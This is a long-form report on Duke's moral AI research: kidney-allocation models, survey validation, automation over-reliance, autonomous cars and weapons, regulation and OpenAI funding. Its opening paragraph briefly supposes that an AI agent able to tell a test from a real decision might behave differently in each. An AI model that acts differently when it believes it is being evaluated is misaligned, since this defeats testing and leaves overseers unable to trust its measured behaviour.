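Repeated surveys would be a good check on a kidney program, because researchers can ask people about the same kinds of patients the program will assess. They would work less well for a machine with many uses. Conitzer pointed out to Sergay that more flexible systems might have to make moral decisions in situations where nobody has data on what people would choose. Surveys also test a system's answers, and an agent that could tell a test from a real decision might behave differently in each.

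Even with kidneys, the people surveyed are not a fixed standard, since Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers can change from one session to the next. A new survey would show if the machine had begun to favour an entirely different sort of patient, but not whether a small disagreement came from a change in the machine or in the people. If people had become used to taking the machine's advice, their answers might also have moved towards its own, so agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the machine was right.

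Sinnott-Armstrong is more convincing when he says that computers are easier to inspect than committees. An auditor can give a program the same case a thousand times and change only the patient's age. A committee would remember the case, and its members would probably guess the purpose of the test. He exaggerated when he told Sergay that you can't test humans, since his own laboratory does, but it would be hard to run such tests on a committee at work.

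He was also too general when he said that a computer would be "much more transparent", because that depends on its design. He had given a better reason for confidence in his own system in 2019, when he said that it works with features people understand, so it can be used to explain why one patient should get the kidney.

A model that people can read may still describe their reasoning wrongly. Cousins and colleagues compared simple weighted models with a threshold model. The two kinds give different accounts of how someone decides, but they are similarly accurate, so accuracy does not show which account is true. This matters a good deal to a committee that wants to know why the computer disagrees with it.

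### Would people stop thinking for themselves?

When Sergay asked whether people would leave morality to machines, Sinnott-Armstrong said no, because "the machine will not be replacing the human". The committee would still decide, and would use the computer to correct its own mistakes. He expected the members to learn from those corrections.

Schaich Borg took the danger more seriously. She told Sergay that people who relied too much on the machine might stop practising their own moral judgment. That judgment would matter most when the machine made a mistake or recommended something inconsistent with their values, because they would need it to notice the problem. She also saw "a big risk" that people would not use the advice at all. Someone with strong feelings about a case may find it painful to hear that their decision conflicts with their values. She thought some people would accept this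 more easily from a machine than from a colleague, while others would find it harsher from a machine.

The same committee could have both problems. Its members might feel reassured when the computer's answer matched theirs and ignore it when it didn't, which would make them more confident without making them more accurate.

Sinnott-Armstrong's reply depends on how the committee spends its time. In his example, the members note their own views before they see the computer's, which protects their first judgments from its influence. But they then discuss only the cases where the computer disagrees with them, and people also learn from discussing cases on which they turn out to agree. Over the years, busy members might also put less effort into their notes. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the book warns that people may trust AI tools too much because they seem so scientific.

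Researchers could test this by letting some committees use the program for a year while others worked without it, and then asking all of them to judge new cases unaided. The committees that had used the program would do better if Sinnott-Armstrong is right, and worse if Schaich Borg's worry is justified. Neither of them offered Sergay any such results, and Schaich Borg said that the team did not yet know how best to present the advice.

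### The forecast that practical use was decades away

Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that putting the research into practice was "decades away", but then made an exception for kidneys, where he expected to see some of it "fairly soon". He expected cars and weapons to take decades. Schaich Borg was more hopeful about cars and said the team's techniques "should be easily generalizable" to them, though she agreed that using the system for kidneys was easier to imagine.

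About six years later, his caution about cars looks sensible. The notice for his August 2026 lecture at Dartmouth still describes transport and the military as future applications. His hopes for kidney allocation look premature, since the team's published experiments still ask people about imaginary patients.

The machines themselves arrived sooner. Penguin's description of the 2024 book begins with "self-driving cars on our streets, autonomous weapons in our armies". This does not refute his forecast, which was about giving such machines moral judgment, not building them. But he had told Sergay that one reason to start the research early was to "get a little bit ahead of the game", and the research is now behind in cars and weapons.

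He expected a long wait partly because a car can rely only on its sensors. He asked how it could detect whether someone on the pavement was elderly or a child, a criminal or a saint. Better cameras and software can help with age, but not with criminal records or saintliness, which are not visible.

It is also unsettled whether a car should take age into account. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that if a car had to hit one of two pedestrians, it might give some preference to a person of 25 over one of 85, who probably has fewer years left to lose. Critics say that this treats one life as more valuable than another. He answered that a year of life would count the same for everybody, and that the younger person has more years ahead. His answer depends on years being the right thing to count, which the critics dispute. He accepted that some people would still object and that different states might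 reach different conclusions.

Sinnott-Armstrong hoped that AI weapons would save lives by making better predictions. In 2019 he imagined an autonomous drone that has found a terrorist group near a hospital and must decide whether to strike or wait. If AI could predict better than a person where the group would go next, the drone could strike later, and fewer attacks would destroy hospitals. According to Szczęch, the book's authors think military AI may reduce accidental deaths, but they also see a danger that it could help terrorists.

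Schwarz (2026) raises a different objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, arguing that responsibility in war "remains a human affair" and that we should ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Sinnott-Armstrong's example concerns a single strike that someone has already decided to carry out. If commanders ordered many more strikes because they trusted the drones to avoid hospitals, more people could die even though each strike was more careful.

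## Regulation, companies and the role of philosophers

Sinnott-Armstrong has also made the case for autonomous weapons to congressional staff. On 15 February 2019 he, Conitzer and the Duke law professor Nita Farahany briefed about 70 staff members over lunch on Capitol Hill. The three called for more federal funding and more ethical inquiry, according to Duke Today's *Duke Experts Talk Artificial Intelligence With Congressional Staff* (2019).

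The fullest account of Sinnott-Armstrong's remarks on weapons is Duke Government Relations' *Controlling the Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is a Two Way Street* (2019). It quotes him as saying that future weapons, "when properly implemented", might be more effective, deter better and kill fewer civilians by mistake. He advised the government not to deploy them too quickly and suggested building ethical oversight into the software. He also thought the Defense Department's top-down way of setting ethical rules might not suit agencies that work as networks.

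Most of the difficulty is in defining "properly implemented". A legislator would need to know how a weapon's error rate should compare with a soldier's, who would measure it and what would happen if the weapon failed. In the Duke accounts, Sinnott-Armstrong does not propose such a test.

Farahany, not Sinnott-Armstrong, told the staff that regulation should develop alongside innovation. She also said that other countries and cultures would reach different ethical conclusions, according to the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *DIBS Faculty Network Members Address Human-AI Issues*. Sinnott-Armstrong's answer to disagreement about kidneys is to let each state try its own rule. That would not work well for weapons, because a country that chooses a permissive rule mostly imposes the risk on people elsewhere, who had no say in it.

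### The proposal to outlaw some self-driving cars

He had been more specific at Duke in October 2016, when he argued that the United States should outlaw self-driving cars that favour the driver over pedestrians. Er explains that programmers would have to decide in advance whose life a car should protect in an accident. Er reports one remark in support of the ban, that buying a car that protects pedestrians could clear one's conscience. That may be a reason to buy such a car, but it doesn't justify banning the others.

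A better argument for a ban is that the owner chooses to take the car onto the road and benefits from it, while the pedestrian hasn't agreed to anything. Buyers also face a collective problem. Each may want the car that protects its own passengers, even if all would prefer to walk in a town without such cars. A law can solve this because it binds every buyer.

The most serious objection is that the ban could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in some region would kill 1,000 people a year and self-driving cars would kill 200. Suppose also that in 20 of those 200 deaths, the car could save either a passenger or a pedestrian, but not both. The law can change who dies in those 20 cases. But if a tenth of drivers keep their old cars because of it, 80 more people will die each year, and some of them will be pedestrians.

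The objection fails if self-driving cars are not much safer or if few buyers care about the rule. It is also weaker against the proposal as Er reports it, which would ban cars from favouring the driver but would not require them to sacrifice the driver. A car that gave everyone's life equal weight would be legal and might put off fewer buyers.

The proposal was for the whole country, but he later told Sergay that states might differ over whether a car should consider a pedestrian's age. The two views are consistent if he thinks that favouring the driver violates pedestrians' rights and that age is a detail communities may settle for themselves, but Er's report doesn't show whether he thinks this.

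Sinnott-Armstrong gave Sergay a more general rule for machines that make moral judgments: test them in one area at a time, and "if it's not aiding in that area, we shouldn't do it". He would start with kidney allocation and perhaps go on to bail, parole and sentencing, where people have time to think. Regulators could turn this rule into a licensing system, but they would first have to decide what counts as helping. A bail program, for example, might reduce crime but keep more harmless people in jail. The abstracts of his lectures from around the time of the book focus on the method rather than legislation.

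### What the book asks of companies

The book's last chapter is about the people who make AI. According to Ethics Unwrapped, it discusses how to get companies to adopt codes of ethics and take them seriously, and how to change the "fail fast and fail often" culture of many start-ups. It also recommends that companies train engineers, designers, marketers and executives to think about moral AI as a system in which many people's decisions affect one another. The Uber crash illustrates why engineers should not be the only ones trained, since managers and state officials had also missed chances to prevent it.

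The same book describes a strong force working against these reforms. It predicts that AI will keep developing very fast because scientists enjoy discovery, companies want profits, and the United States and China each fear losing the race. A company that delays a product to follow its code may lose customers to one that doesn't. Codes and training can help prevent careless mistakes, but a law that applies to every company would probably do more to prevent mistakes caused by competition.

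In his talks, Sinnott-Armstrong gives these recommendations much less attention than the method. Schaich Borg warns in her slides for *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence* that technical tools alone cannot ensure the ethical use of AI, and she refers her audience to the book for the rest.

The team also involves the public in its research. Schaich Borg told Sergay that it was developing a website where people anywhere in the world could record their moral judgments. In 2017 and 2018 the team asked participants whether people or computers should make decisions in a wide range of situations, according to Bass Connections' Duke project page, *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*. This question lets people reject the use of AI altogether, which they cannot do when asked to choose between two patients. In the later interview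 study by Keswani and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and a good deal of human oversight.

### What philosophers do, and what they still decide

Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that the team was not trying to "take our favorite moral theory, build it into a machine" and have everybody agree. He gives philosophers the more modest job of clarifying concepts, helping to find morally relevant features and looking for errors in reasoning, while computer scientists build the models and neuroscientists study how people decide. When Sergay asked whether machines could become conscious, for instance, he replied that philosophers had distinguished 17 notions of consciousness and that Sergay would have to explain which one he meant.

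Philosophical work can change the models. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors cite a 1988 argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan to support their doubts about simply adding up features. They also explain that using "utility functions", the scores that represent a person's choices, does not commit them to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Someone may count a patient's past crimes for reasons unrelated to consequences, and a score can still represent that choice.

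The team has sometimes started from theory. One part of the 2017–2018 project used moral philosophy and game theory to design situations for people to judge, including the trust game, in which one player gives money to another and hopes to get some back. The researchers then used participants' moral ratings to refine the theory, so the philosophers still partly deferred to the participants.

The researchers still make ethical decisions, starting with whom to ask. Keswani and colleagues interviewed lay people, but they cite earlier research that found significant differences between the allocation policies preferred by ethicists, health professionals and the general public. A team that surveyed only doctors might therefore build a system that allocates differently, and researchers can't use a survey to decide whose answers should count.

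Another decision is what to do when the public disagrees with a good argument. Schaich Borg told Sergay that kidney exchanges used only medical and practical criteria, and that one could make "a convincing argument" for this, but most people the team had asked disagreed. She called the matter an empirical question, about what people think, and not a normative one, about what is right. That is true of whether people want other criteria, but whether an exchange should adopt them for that reason is a normative question.

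Some ethical choices are hidden in the mathematics. Cousins and colleagues build their model on axioms, or basic rules, that they call "somewhat prescriptive". One axiom requires that a person's probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C together determine their probability of choosing A over C. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so if the first two probabilities are both 70%, the third is about 84%.

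This axiom rules out some ordinary ways of thinking. If three patients are identical, the order in which they appear should not matter, so each comparison between them must come out at 50%. Two probabilities of 50% must therefore always produce a third of 50%. But someone might ignore a two-year difference in waiting time and not a four-year one. If three patients are alike except that A has waited six years, B four and C two, this person is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C, which the axiom doesn't allow.

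One person interviewed by Keswani and colleagues dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as small. Cousins and colleagues accept that breaking an axiom is not necessarily bad reasoning, but the designers of a program that corrects for people's confusion must still decide whether to correct this pattern.

Some interview participants who were parents worried that this was why they favoured patients with dependents. Being a parent may have made them partial, or it may have taught them how much a child needs a parent. Sinnott-Armstrong leaves it to the participants to decide which. That is itself a philosophical position, and someone who thinks people can be wrong about their own biases would reject it.

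Philosophers who work for an AI company can have a more direct influence. At Anthropic, for example, they help write the principles it uses to train its Claude models. They have to defend what they write, and a critic can point to the sentence that seems wrong. In Sinnott-Armstrong's project, the ethical choices are harder to find because they are spread across the sample, the list of features and the axioms. But the surveys give outsiders evidence of what people beyond the company think, which a company's document does not.

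### Who paid for the research

Four grants are connected with the moral AI project. The details come from Duke University, Bass Connections and two pages that each cover one grant: Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* and Duke University's *Making Moral AI*. The amount of the OpenAI grant comes from press reports.

| Funder | Dates | Amount | Title |
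|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015–2018 | Misprinted as "$200,00" | How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence |
| John Templeton Foundation | Awarded 2017 | $225,000 | Towards a Culture of Questioning |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | July 2018–August 2020 | $205,147 | How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence |
| OpenAI | July 2022–June 2026 | $1 million | Making Moral AI |

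Schaich Borg directed the 2018 grant, and Sinnott-Armstrong leads the OpenAI one. The OpenAI grant is for developing algorithms that predict people's moral judgments when relevant features conflict "in medicine, law, and business", according to a Duke press release quoted by eWeek.

*Predicting moral decisions*, a report by the German technology news site Heise, describes a three-year award ending in 2025, while the dates on Duke's page cover four years. An extension would explain the difference, but Duke's page doesn't mention one. Heise also says the money pays for a professorship, whereas Duke lists it as a research grant.

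In November 2024 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that Sinnott-Armstrong had told it he would not be able to talk about the work. But Heise reported that he was "not allowed" to talk (translated from German), which implies that somebody had forbidden it. Neither report gives a reason, and he does not appear to have explained the refusal publicly since.

The project itself was not secret. Stories of Impact had disclosed OpenAI's support in March 2024, eight months earlier. Schaich Borg's slides name OpenAI as a funder and describe the personal "moral GPS" she hopes to build. Two of the team's papers from the summer of 2024, including the one by Boerstler and colleagues, acknowledge OpenAI's financial support. Sinnott-Armstrong and two co-authors also acknowledge it in the 2025 interview study.

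The papers' findings about unstable answers and over-simple models point to weaknesses in the team's own approach. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tests a way to learn someone's values with fewer questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. The researchers tried it on simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. When patients had ten features and the simulated people changed their values after 20 or 30 answers, the technique often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. One version still helped when people's values were stable and only their answers were unreliable.

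OpenAI's money therefore did not prevent the team from publishing results that are awkward for anyone hoping to build morality into AI quickly. But the published papers can't show whether OpenAI influenced which questions the team asked, or whether it received unpublished results. The grant agreement would be better evidence, since it would show whether the company could review papers, delay them or keep some of the work confidential.

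The published work is also narrower than the grant's stated purpose. Duke University's *Scholarly Works* list of his publications up to June 2026 includes several studies of kidney allocation, but no title that describes an algorithm for predicting moral judgments in law or business. Schaich Borg's slides list job applications and promotions as areas the team was moving into, so some of that research may be unfinished or unpublished.
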